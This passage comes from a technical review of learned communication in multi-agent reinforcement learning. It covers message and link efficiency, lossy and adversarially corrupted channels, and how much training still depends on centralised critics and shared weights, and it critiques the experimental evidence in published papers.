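The first distribution takes all the other agents' actions into account, and the second leaves out agent $j$'s. If considering another car's action raises the probability of braking from 50% to 80%, the divergence is 0.19. For a car on the far side of the grid, the two distributions are the same, so the divergence is zero. At run time, a small network predicts from agent $i$'s observation and agent $j$'s identity whether contacting agent $j$ is worthwhile.

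This label measures the influence of the other agent's action, which may differ from the value of its information. A lookout that has found the prey could have a very useful message even if its next move affects no other agent. Vijay and colleagues also point out that I2C's request and reply must both arrive before the agents act, which a slow link may not allow.

MAGIC has a scheduler that chooses a directed graph at each step to determine who sends to whom, and an attention network that weights the messages. Zhang and colleagues counted the messages MAGIC sent in two tasks with five agents on a 10×10 grid. The agents are identical in predator-prey but have different roles in predator-capture-prey. A message to four agents counts as four, and the figures are averages over 100 episodes. Messages per step are calculated from the other two columns.

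| Task and system | Steps | Messages | Messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, IC3Net | 25.6 | 343 | 13.4 |
| Predator-prey, MAGIC | 13.5 | 331 | 24.5 |
| Predator-prey, learned order | 16.3 | 98 | 6.0 |
| Predator-capture-prey, IC3Net | 52.6 | 842 | 16.0 |
| Predator-capture-prey, MAGIC | 38.8 | 1,257 | 32.4 |
| Predator-capture-prey, learned order | 20.4 | 138 | 6.8 |

MAGIC sent slightly fewer messages than IC3Net in predator-prey only because it finished in about half the time. Five agents that each message all the others once send 20 messages, so MAGIC's 24.5 per step must come from more than one round of communication.

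The "learned order" rows show Zhang and colleagues' own system, which puts the agents in a sequence. Earlier agents send their observations and intended actions to later ones. The system used far fewer messages than MAGIC but took about three more steps in predator-prey. It was the fastest system when the agents had different roles. However, later agents have to wait for earlier ones, and the message count does not include this delay.

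The count may also leave out the traffic needed to choose the links. In the general training scheme of *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025), a central controller computes the communication graph from all the agents' hidden states. If a deployed team chose its links this way, the agents would first have to send those states to the controller.

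CommFormer, a transformer-based system from 2024, avoids this by learning one sparse graph and keeping it fixed. Canesse and colleagues left the fixed sparse graph out of their junction tests because the cars that need to communicate keep changing. In their other tests, a graph with half the links could send messages twice as long within the same budget, but it did worse than the full graph and its results varied more.

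ECNet can also decide separately for each pair of agents whether to send a message. To test this, Vijay and colleagues put six agents in three pairs, with one agent in each pair knowing which of five actions earns a reward. The rewarded action changes every five steps, so an informed agent needs to send only four messages in a 20-step episode, all to its partner. One trained model learned this pattern of links. Across runs, though, the informed agents in the best version sent 10.7 ± 9.4 messages, and their partners, who had nothing to report, sent 6.2 ± 8.4.

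The returns in this experiment are hard to interpret. With TarMAC's attention and Gumbel-softmax gates, no agent sent any messages, yet the uninformed agents averaged 12.0 points out of 20, when guessing would earn about 4. The average probably includes the half of the episodes without a message penalty, in which the gates were always open. If the agents scored 20 in those episodes and 4 in the rest, the average would be exactly 12.

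The trade-off is clearer in the same study's predator-prey task with ten predators, where each agent has a single gate for all its messages.

| System | Messages per agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC, no gate | 711 | 81 ± 7% |
| TarMAC, low penalty, Gumbel-softmax | 182 | 83 ± 5% |
| Averaging, high penalty, Gumbel-softmax | 25 | 59 ± 8% |
| Averaging, high penalty, REINFORCE | 6 | 37 ± 20% |
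| No messages | 0 | 14 ± 6% |

Sending far fewer messages than TarMAC's 182 reduced success, but 25 messages per agent were still far better than none. The penalty did not change message length, which stayed at 48 numbers for TarMAC and 64 for averaging.

### Penalising information

The information bottleneck is a way to limit what a message contains. If $X$ is what the sender has seen, $Y$ is what the receiver needs in order to act well and $M$ is the message, the aim is to maximise

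$$I(M;Y) - \lambda\, I(M;X).$$

The first term rewards information that predicts good action. The second penalises every bit the message reveals about the sender's input, which discourages irrelevant detail. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct $Y$, so the expected return replaces the first term.

IMAC, from 2020, brought this idea to learned messages. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, explain the method and build on it. The sender's network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each number in the message, and the agent sends a random draw from that normal distribution. The penalty is the divergence from a standard normal distribution, which for one number is

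$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, the message is pure noise and the penalty is zero. With $\mu = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.32 nats, or about 3.3 bits. Averaged over situations, the penalty is an upper bound on the information in the message, but it can be far above the true amount. For example, if a sender used $\mu = 2$ and $s = 0.5$ in every situation, its messages would carry no information, but the average penalty would still be about 3.3 bits.

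The penalty also doesn't shorten the message. A vector of 32 numbers still has 32 numbers after training, even if they carry only a few bits of information. To send less data, an engineer would have to round the numbers and encode them efficiently.

### Making messages shorter

In CommNet, the message is the agent's hidden state, so reducing it to four numbers also leaves the agent only four numbers for choosing its own action. SLIM, the system of Canesse and colleagues, instead passes the full encoding of each observation straight to the agent's policy and sends only a small projection of it to the other agents. The receiver combines the messages using attention and can also keep a cache of all earlier messages.

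The table shows results at a budget of 64, averaged over four training runs. The cars at the junction have no vision.

| System | Predator-prey, medium: steps | Junction, easy: success | Junction, medium: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 24.8 ± 1.0 | 31.2 ± 19.2% | 77.0 ± 5.3% |
| IC3Net | 20.1 ± 2.5 | 85.8 ± 10.0% | 80.6 ± 7.4% |
| TarMAC | 17.9 ± 3.5 | 65.5 ± 29.6% | 71.0 ± 2.9% |
| CommFormer, all links | 14.1 ± 1.5 | 84.5 ± 13.2% | 96.0 ± 4.3% |
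| SLIM | 12.6 ± 0.2 | 99.3 ± 0.3% | 97.2 ± 0.8% |

SLIM needed 13.1 ± 0.2 steps in the medium predator-prey task with eight numbers per message, barely more than with 64. In the traffic-junction task, Canesse and colleagues report that SLIM's success dropped slightly under the tightest communication limits, while the other systems' success generally dropped much more.

SLIM works well with short messages, but the comparison does not show why. SLIM was already ahead at the largest budget. Its messages also arrive before the agents act, whereas TarMAC's arrive one step late, which is a serious disadvantage at a junction. The baselines may also have trained poorly, since CommNet did far worse on the easy level than on the medium one. Adding a small projection layer to CommNet and leaving everything else unchanged would test the separation more fairly.

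MARC, by Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, keeps its messages at ten numbers but compresses them for the journey. It uses the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in signal processing, which rewrites a list of $C$ numbers as a sum of waves:

$$X_k = 2\sum_{n=1}^{C} x_n \cos\frac{\pi k\,(n-\frac12)}{C}.$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th number in the message. The sender transmits only some of the coefficients $X_k$, and the receiver inverts the transform to get an approximate message of the original length. For example, the message (1, 2, 3, 4) has the coefficients 20, −6.31, 0 and −0.45. From the first two alone, the receiver recovers (1.04, 1.90, 3.10, 3.96). If the same numbers are sent in the order (1, 4, 2, 3), it recovers (2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0), which is much less accurate. The method works best when neighbouring numbers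 are similar. In a learned message they need not be, but agents that train with the compression in place could learn to send messages in which they are.

MARC also trains its messages to help predict the agents' next observations. This differs from the information bottleneck, because a detail can predict the next observation without mattering to any action. Pina and colleagues support this objective with a theorem that adding past messages cannot increase uncertainty about the next observation, but the theorem holds for any message, including a useless one.

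Pina and colleagues tested compression on StarCraft II battles and report the results as learning curves. Performance fell as compression increased, though in one battle agents using compressed messages still did much better than agents that didn't communicate. It is unclear exactly how much the messages shrank, because the paper describes 40% compression both as leaving six of the ten numbers and as reducing messages to 40% of their size, which would leave four.

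A sender may not know in advance how much of its message will get through. Vindbjerg and colleagues therefore train agents to put the most useful information first. In their channel, only the first $k$ of 32 numbers arrive, and the receiver gets zeros for the rest. Their system, AH-VIB, generates the numbers one at a time, with each depending only on those before it. It adds a training term,

$$\max(0,\; Q_{\text{full}} - Q_k),$$

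which penalises any drop in the critic's estimate of team reward when the message is cut after $k$ numbers.

Three agents with limited vision search a 50×50 grid and inspect three objects. AH-VIB had the best average return when 10% or 25% of the message arrived (three or eight numbers), and CommNet did best at 75% and 100%. With eight numbers, AH-VIB's return was −0.2 ± 0.5, compared with −6.2 ± 21.6 for an ordinary information bottleneck. With the full message, CommNet scored −0.1 ± 0.3, AH-VIB −0.4 ± 2.2 and the ordinary bottleneck −7.3 ± 23.0. CommNet's return fell to −1.8 ± 10.1 when only three numbers arrived.

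These returns are a poor measure of how well the agents inspected the objects. Discovering everything on the grid earns about 1 point in total, while the team loses 0.5 points for each step that two agents spend within three cells of each other. Two such steps therefore cancel the reward for a perfect inspection, and agents that kept apart and found nothing would score about zero. The experiment is reasonable evidence that short prefixes help agents stay apart, but much weaker evidence that they help agents share a map.

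### What the savings were measured in

None of these experiments counted the bits sent over a physical link. At most, they counted the messages or numerical values sent, and some results concern only a penalty applied during training.

| System | What the method reduces | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| G2ANet | links | task success, not links cut |
| MAGIC and learned order | links | messages sent |
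| ECNet | messages | messages sent |
| SLIM | message length | numbers sent |
| MARC | message length | share of the message removed or kept |
| AH-VIB | message length, information | numbers delivered, divergence penalty |
| IMAC-style bottleneck | information | divergence penalty |

Zhang and colleagues also added terms to the training objective that penalise high entropy within a message and similarity between the agents' messages. This raised G2ANet's success rate at the easy junction from 96.1% to 98.6% and MAGIC's from 96.7% to 100%. The paper calls this communication efficiency, but the messages stayed the same length, so the terms improved training without reducing the load on the link.

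### Lost messages

*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes channel models in which each message disappears with a fixed probability, random noise changes its numbers, or individual bits flip. In a bursty channel, noise switches between a low and a high level, so errors come in clusters. Messages can also combine, so that a receiver gets only their sum and can't tell them apart. CommNet's agents always work under nearly this condition.

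Sending fewer messages makes each loss more harmful. If a link drops each message independently with 20% probability, sending a warning in three successive steps instead of one reduces the chance that it never arrives from 20% to 0.8%. Liu and colleagues describe temporal message control, which balances the number of messages against this risk. An agent sends a new message only if it differs enough from the last one or if too much time has passed, and receivers keep using the last message until it expires.

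*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trains agents to treat intact and lost messages differently. Its channel model gives every link a status of 1 if the message gets through and 0 if it does not. The training reward then becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \alpha \sum_{\text{intact}} I(m;a) - \eta \sum_{\text{lost}} I(m;a),$$

where $I(m;a)$ is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are weights. The first sum encourages agents to respond to intact messages, and the second discourages any dependence on lost ones.

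The researchers added this reward to MADDPG and trained the agents with 20% of messages dropped at random. They then tested the agents on a channel with distance thresholds of 5, 3 and 1, where lower thresholds lose more messages. The table gives average returns for a chase and for a game in which a team must reach a landmark without revealing it to an opponent.

| Task and training | No loss | Light | Medium | Heavy |
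|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, perfect channel | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| Chase, 20% dropped | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Chase, 20% dropped, new reward | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |
| Chase, no communication | 5.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 71.2 |
| Hidden landmark, perfect channel | −6.7 | −26.6 | −38.6 | −45.3 |
| Hidden landmark, 20% dropped | −6.8 | −10.8 | −22.4 | −27.3 |
| Hidden landmark, 80% dropped | −6.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −6.8 |
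| Hidden landmark, 20% dropped, new reward | −5.8 | −6.4 | −7.7 | −8.8 |
| Hidden landmark, no communication | −75.5 | −14.0 | −8.8 | −7.8 |

Agents trained on a perfect channel failed badly when messages went missing. Dropping some messages during training prevented this in the chase. In the other game, dropping 20% of messages was not enough, and agents trained with 80% dropped did better when many messages were lost than agents trained with the new reward.

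The new reward brought large gains in the chase, but probably not by improving communication. The agents did no worse under heavy message loss than with a perfect channel, so they can't have depended much on their messages. Most of the gain came from the reward's term for lost messages, which on its own raised the return from 70.3 to 120.5 even in tests where no messages were lost. It is also unclear what this term corrects, because a lost message reaches the receiver as zeros and its content can't influence the action.

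The returns of the agents without communication are also puzzling, because they vary with channel quality, which should not affect these agents. A possible explanation is that the agents trained with empty messages but received real ones in the tests. Heavy loss would then make nearly all messages empty again, as in training, so the return under heavy loss, 71.2, would be the fairest estimate of what agents can achieve in the chase without messages. That is almost the same as the 75.9 for ordinary communication on a perfect channel, and the spreads are very large (±70.9 and ±65.3 respectively).

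The study also used a channel that switches between one good state and several bad ones. Its three levels of loss had much less effect, and agents trained on a perfect channel still earned 72.9, 67.2 and 54.4 in the chase. The researchers suggest that the bad periods or the 25-step episodes may have been too short. Training agents on the same channel used in testing helped more. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, it improved the return under medium distance-based loss from −127.6 to −98.0.

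### Corrupted messages

A missing message is easier to recognise than a false one. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) studied teams in which an attacker controls one agent's messages but not its actions. The attacker learns to reduce the team's reward through reinforcement learning, but is penalised for changing the messages too much. As a defence, one network estimates which messages are false and another tries to restore them before they reach the other agents. Both networks learn from examples with known correct answers.

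The table shows TarMAC's success rate at the traffic junction over five training runs.

| Level | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

The filter recovered about three quarters of the loss on the easy level. On the hard level, the differences are too small compared with the spread to show much. The attack did more damage to CommNet in a predator-prey task with three predators, where it cut the return by 40%, or by 33% when failed attempts to catch prey carried a penalty. CommNet's return hardly fell at the start of training, when the attacker's changes were close to random noise, so a test with random noise can make a channel look much safer than it is.

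The filter also stops working well once the attacker adapts. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker again, CommNet's return fell by about 30% without the penalty for failed catches and 20% with it. They then trained a set of attackers and defenders against each other. This raised the expected return from a single filter's 40.7 to 41.8 without the penalty, and from 31.9 to 35.4 with it.

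## What is still centralised during training

Limited or unreliable links mainly affect agents at run time. Foerster and colleagues place no limits on communication during centralised training and argue that this suits many real problems, such as training a group of robots in a simulator.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as centralised. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists ATOC among the systems with a joint critic, while *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) gives it as an example of decentralised training. ATOC's critic takes only one agent's observation and action as input, but the agents share their weights and stored experience, and gradients pass between them. *A Modular Perspective for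 Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) argues that papers should describe the training mode, the communication and the reward as separate modules.

### Six kinds of dependence

A "central controller" can mean any of the following:

- Joint control: one network takes in all the observations and computes all the actions.
- Shared weights: all agents use the same network weights, so each agent's experience changes every agent.
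- Crossing gradients: a receiver's error adjusts the sender's network.
- A joint critic or baseline: the estimate of future reward uses information from all agents.
- Pooled experience: one program collects every agent's data and trains on it together.
- A common reward: every agent learns from the team's total or average.

| System | Joint control | Shared weights | Crossing gradients | What the critic or baseline sees | Experience | Reward |
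|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | no | optional | yes | one agent's history and received messages | batches of 32 episodes | common |
| CommNet | yes | yes | yes | all agents' observations | batches of 288 episodes | common |
| VAIN | yes | yes | yes | no critic | recorded games or simulator data | none, learns from correct answers |
| ATOC | no | yes | yes | one agent's observation and action | one store for all agents | individual or common |
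| IC3Net | no | yes | yes, except through the gate | no joint critic | batches from 16 processes | individual |
| TarMAC | no | yes | yes | all hidden states and actions | batches of 16 | common |

CommNet is the most centralised of the systems that learn from reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues define it as one controller whose input is all the agents' observations strung together. An extra output on the same network provides the baseline $b$, which therefore depends on all the observations too. After each episode, the weights change by

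$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t\left[\frac{\partial \log p(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{s}_t,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t} r_k - b(\mathbf{s}_t,\theta)\Big) - 0.03\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t} r_k - b(\mathbf{s}_t,\theta)\Big)^2\right].$$

The first term is REINFORCE, and the second moves the baseline towards the reward that followed.

Singh and colleagues dropped the single controller because one network with one training objective can't serve agents with different rewards. They treat IC3Net as several copies of a large network. The copies share weights, and each controls one agent. They add that this makes little difference to the code, which can still run one large network.

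### One TarMAC update

TarMAC has every dependence on the list except joint control. Das and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The program runs a batch of episodes and records each agent's observations, incoming messages, hidden states and actions, along with the team's reward.
2. The critic takes all the hidden states and actions at one time step and estimates the future reward $\hat Q_t$. With twenty cars, its input is $20 \times 128 = 2{,}560$ numbers plus the twenty actions.
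3. The program corrects the critic using its own next estimate. Suppose the critic estimated −3.0, the team then received −1.0 and the next estimate is −2.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corrected value is $-1.0 + 0.99 \times (-2.5) \approx -3.5$, so training lowers the first estimate slightly.
4. Each agent's policy gradient uses the same joint estimate:
$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i^t \mid h_i^t)\;\hat Q_t(h_1^t,\dots,h_N^t,a_1^t,\dots,a_N^t)\big].$$
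5. Backpropagation carries this gradient from the agent's action into its hidden state, then through the attention weights into the senders' signatures and values, and from there into the senders' earlier hidden states.
6. The program adds up the gradients from all agents and changes the one set of weights that they share.

One machine therefore has to gather all the hidden states, actions and messages, the team's reward and the internal activations of every agent's network.

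Agents could exchange message gradients without a central machine. Each gradient has as many numbers as its message, so the receiver could send it back over the same link. If twenty cars each send a 48-number message to every other car, this would add $20 \times 19 \times 48 = 18{,}240$ numbers per time step. The joint critic and the shared weights are harder to distribute because they depend on data from every agent.

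### What remains at run time

After training, the team can discard the critic, and each agent can run its own copy of the policy network. Das and colleagues point out that even CommNet could in principle run this way, since an agent needs only its own state and the average of the incoming messages.

The agents still have to exchange messages synchronously. In TarMAC, messages sent at one time step arrive at the next. CommNet can run several rounds of communication before each action, and an agent can't finish a round until it has every other agent's messages from the previous round.

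The agents also need compatible weights. Suppose two TarMAC teams train separately and end up identical, except that every number in the second team's signatures and queries has the opposite sign. The dot products within each team are the same, so both teams work equally well. But if a receiver from one team gets messages from the other, every score changes sign. Scaled scores of 2, 0 and −1 become −2, 0 and 1. The attention weights change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71, so the receiver gives the most weight to the least relevant message.

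### Does a joint critic help?

Centralised training is supposed to help agents agree on a code, show which actions deserve credit and make the gradients less noisy. The first benefit is the most plausible, because agents with shared weights encode the same situation in the same way, so a receiver only has to learn one code. DIAL needed shared weights to reach the best protocol in the digit games.

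The other two benefits are the usual argument for a joint critic. Das and colleagues, for example, state that TarMAC's critic considerably reduces the variance of the policy gradient because it takes all agents' actions into account. Lyu and colleagues found that earlier papers had rarely tested such claims, which their own analysis contradicts.

They first prove that joint and individual critics give the same policy gradient on average, if both have learned accurate values for the current policies. They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The table shows the team's reward, and its last column shows agent 1's average reward if agent 2 chooses at random.

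| Agent 1's action | Agent 2: $u_1$ | Agent 2: $u_2$ | Agent 2: $u_3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| $u_3$ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose $u_1$. An individual critic values $u_1$ at −6.3, so agent 1 learns to avoid it. A joint critic learns that the pair $(u_1, u_1)$ is worth 11, but agent 1's update uses the value of $u_1$ paired with whatever action agent 2 actually took, and this also averages −6.3. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on $u_3$ and earned 5, while a controller that chose both actions always found the pair worth 11.

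The second result is that a joint critic makes the gradient at least as noisy as an individual one. Suppose one agent picks cereal for breakfast and its partner picks milk or vodka to go with it. Cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns 0. If the partner picks milk half the time, a joint critic assigns cereal a value of 3 in some updates and 0 in others, while an individual critic always assigns it 1.5, the average over the partner's choices. The same happens with observations that only the partner has.

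Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate values are a strong assumption. An individual critic is harder to train because its targets change with the other agents' behaviour, so its estimates tend to be more biased. In practice, choosing a joint critic over individual ones means accepting more variance in exchange for less bias.

In their experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, joint and individual critics performed similarly in most tasks, including predator-prey and StarCraft battles. Individual critics did better in several others. In one, two agents have to open the same door and avoid a tiger, and they can listen first to find out where it is. Agents trained with a joint critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once. In a target-catching task, the joint critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12, which increases the variety of observations a partner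 might have.

However, these agents had no channel, and the first result doesn't carry over to gradients that pass between agents. In the game where Foerster and colleagues showed that RIAL's learning signal cancels, the agents' bits $s^1$ and $s^2$ and agent 2's action $a^2$ must add up to an even number. Suppose a larger message makes agent 2 slightly more likely to choose $a^2 = s^2$, which earns +1 when $s^1 = 0$ and −1 when $s^1 = 1$. A joint critic distinguishes the two cases, so its gradient raises the message in the first and lowers it in the second. A critic that receives only agent 2's information can't interpret the message yet and values both actions at 0, so the sender gets no learning signal.

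A joint critic can therefore help agents start communicating, which is a better argument for TarMAC's design than lower variance. REINFORCE doesn't need a joint critic to avoid the problem because it uses the reward the team actually received.

ATOC's critic has a more basic limitation. Jiang and Lu define it as $Q(o_i, a_i)$, so the highest-valued action for each observation doesn't depend on the messages. If the critic were accurate and the policy always chose that action, messages would make no difference. Yet trained ATOC agents occupied far fewer landmarks with their messages switched off, so either training stopped well before reaching that point or the published equations leave something out.

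Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared a nearly optimal central controller with four agents acting separately, each inspecting and repairing one part of a system. When all four parts had to work, the agents did 0.3 ± 0.4% worse than the controller on average. When one working part was enough, they did 10.3 ± 3.9% worse, because they had to coordinate which parts to maintain. The best method there combined a joint critic with shared weights and came within 6.3% of the controller. A joint critic may therefore sometimes help, but this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of sharing weights.

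### The noise that messages add

Zhu and colleagues studied agents whose critics exchange messages during training but whose policies never receive any. This suits teams that must keep their data private at run time. They proved that the policy gradient in this setup is at least as noisy as with a joint critic, even if the messages contain complete information and the receiver decodes them perfectly. This is because the sender draws its messages at random, which adds variation to the critic's estimates.

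Their remedy is a baseline that depends on the received messages $m$ as well as the agent's history $h$:

$$b^*(h,m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\,Q(h,a,m)\,S\,]}{\mathbb{E}_a[S]}, \qquad S = \|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid h)\|^2.$$

For example, a car brakes with probability 0.8, and its critic values braking at −1 and driving on at −5. The best baseline is then $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times (-5) = -4.2$. Braking scores 3.2 above it and driving on 0.8 below it. The gradients of the log-probability with respect to the score for braking are 0.2 and −0.8, so the update is 0.64 whichever action the car takes. Without a baseline, the update would be −0.2 if the car brakes and 4 if it drives on. If another message lowered both values by 2, the baseline would also fall by 2 and the update would stay the same. The baseline can't remove noise that changes the difference between the two actions' values.

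A second training term keeps each policy close to the one its critic favours. The researchers added both terms to two systems, IPPO-Comm and GAAC (from the same paper as G2ANet). The table shows the standard deviation of the gradient's size across eight training runs, in units of 0.01. MAPPO has a joint critic and no messages.

| System | StarCraft, 6 against 8 | Traffic, medium | Traffic, hard |
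|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.81 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| IPPO-Comm | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| IPPO-Comm, both additions | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GAAC | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| GAAC, both additions | 0.40 | 0.04 | <0.01 |

The additions reduced the variation in all six tasks and generally improved performance. Support for the theorem is weaker, because GAAC varied more than MAPPO in five of the six tasks but IPPO-Comm did so in only three. The measure is also indirect, since the theorem is about the noise in individual gradient estimates, whereas the table compares the size of gradients between whole training runs. The experiment also does not measure the noise that messages add when policies receive them, as in DIAL and TarMAC.

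### Training without the centre

In *F2A2*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2020) list drawbacks of a central trainer, including heavy data traffic, a single point of failure and greater exposure to attack. They also say that the information the trainer has to process grows exponentially with the number of agents. The number of possible joint actions does grow exponentially, but the data to collect in TarMAC grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

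The simplest alternative is RIAL with separate weights, which needs only a common reward. With four prisoners, however, it did no better than agents with no channel. Other methods remove some of the dependencies and keep more of the benefits.

**Averaging critics.** Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, give each agent its own policy, critic and private reward. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the steps. Agent $i$ first computes an error from its own reward $r^i$ and its running average reward $\mu^i$:

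$$\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',\mathbf{a}';\omega^i) - Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega^i).$$

It uses the error to adjust its critic's parameters from $\omega^i$ to $\tilde\omega^i$, then takes a weighted average with its neighbours:

$$\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\omega^j.$$

Suppose three agents stand in a line, and their critics have the single parameters 0, 0 and 9. The middle agent weights all three equally, and each end agent gives its own parameter a weight of 2/3 and its neighbour's 1/3. If nothing else changes, one round of averaging gives 0, 3 and 6, and a second gives 1, 3 and 5. The third agent's parameter has now affected the first agent's, although the two have no direct link. The parameters approach their average of 3, so the critics come to estimate the team's average reward without any agent revealing its own reward.

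Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges if the critics are linear. But every agent has to observe the full state and everyone's actions, which removes the main reason for having a channel. The agents exchange critic parameters rather than messages about what they see.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) presents NeurComm, which is designed for systems such as traffic lights, where each agent can communicate only with its neighbours. Each agent has its own policy and critic. A message contains the sender's observation, its latest action probabilities and its previous hidden state. Neighbours can see from the probabilities how the sender currently behaves, which reduces non-stationarity. The receiver keeps the parts of the message separate instead of averaging or adding them.

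Each agent learns from a reward that counts distant agents less:

$$R_i = \sum_{\tau \ge t}\gamma^{\tau-t}\sum_j \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_{j,\tau},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an intersection four links away has a weight of 0.66. With $\alpha = 0$ each agent considers only its own reward, and with $\alpha = 1$ they all have the team's.

Chu and colleagues tested NeurComm on a 5×5 grid of intersections, a network of 28 intersections in Monaco and a line of cars with adaptive cruise control. They report that it learned faster and controlled traffic better than earlier protocols. If each intersection on the grid is linked only to its neighbours, an observation from one corner crosses eight links to reach the opposite corner and arrives seven steps, or 35 seconds, late. Training isn't fully local, because the agents share all rewards, gradients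 cross the links and the training batches contain global information.

**Local objectives for messages.** Eccles and colleagues' rewards for signalling and listening need no crossing gradients, because each agent can compute them itself.

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, train the sender to compress its observation into a message from which it can reconstruct the observation. This gives the messages a stable link to what the sender sees, without any feedback from a receiver. However, the sender may use capacity on details that no receiver needs. Agents that train separately can also arrive at different codes, so a receiver may have to learn each one.

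**Local experience.** *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) adapts MADDPG, which normally has joint critics. Each agent keeps its own store of experience, and its critic receives only that agent's observations and reward and the actions all agents actually took. Its policy network takes the agent's own observation and outputs an action for every agent on the team. The agent carries out its own action and uses the others as guesses at what its partners will do.

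Because these guesses may conflict, two versions also bring the critics closer together. One replaces each critic with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters. The other adds a penalty for differing from them:

$$\zeta\sum_j C(i,j)\,\frac{\|\omega^i-\omega^j\|^2}{\|\omega^j\|^2},$$

where $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $C(i,j)$ the weight of each neighbour. Direct averaging is risky for neural networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes units that do different jobs.

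In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, ordinary MADDPG scored best with two or three agents. With four or five, the decentralised versions scored about the same and learned faster. With ten, MADDPG and the version with direct averaging were unstable, while the other two stayed stable. Neither way of linking the critics improved on fully separate training. No method learned an effective policy with more than three agents, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger teams. The agents also don't communicate at run time.

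| Method | What it removes | What it still needs or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | central critic, shared weights, common reward | full state and all actions visible to everyone |
| NeurComm | joint critic, shared weights | shared rewards, crossing gradients, global training batches |
| Eccles and colleagues | crossing gradients | extra objectives that don't teach a protocol |
| Lin and colleagues | crossing gradients | message capacity for details nobody may need |
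| Bolliger and colleagues | joint observations, pooled experience | everyone's actual actions, possibly conflicting guesses |

None of these methods combines a learned run-time channel, private rewards and partial observation with training that uses only local data.

### Strangers, different owners and later learning

The remaining dependences matter little if one company trains a whole fleet in a simulator and installs the same network in every car, but much more when cars from different makers meet at a junction. Each maker's cars may understand one another well and still misread the other makers' messages, as in the example with opposite signs. Training each fleet longer on its own would not help. The makers would have to agree on a common network or message format, or the cars would have to learn unfamiliar codes on the road.

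Owners of different agents may also refuse to join central training. Hidden states summarise what an agent has observed, so whoever runs a joint critic gets access to every owner's data. Another problem is that gradients passed between agents shape a sender's messages to suit the receiver, as happened to the prey in IC3Net.

Learning after deployment is difficult even with a single owner. Chu and colleagues note that operators of networked systems rarely allow it, for safety and efficiency. Operators instead train and test a model offline, then monitor it in use and retrain it if its performance drops. If one car kept learning on its own, its messages could drift from the code that the other cars had learned. Freezing the part of the network that produces messages would prevent this. But TarMAC computes messages and actions from the same hidden state, so most of the network would have to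 stay fixed, and the car could improve only a little.

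## Testing whether messages matter

Papers on learned channels usually compare agents that have a channel with agents that don't, but the messages may not be the reason the first group scores higher. A channel adds weights and often whole layers, so the two groups have networks of different sizes. Gradients that pass between agents can improve training even if the finished agents hardly need their messages. This may be why ATOC's agents kept about four fifths of their advantage in the pushball task with messages switched off. New systems also tend to change several things at once. IC3Net's lead in the traffic junction task, for example, came from individual rewards.

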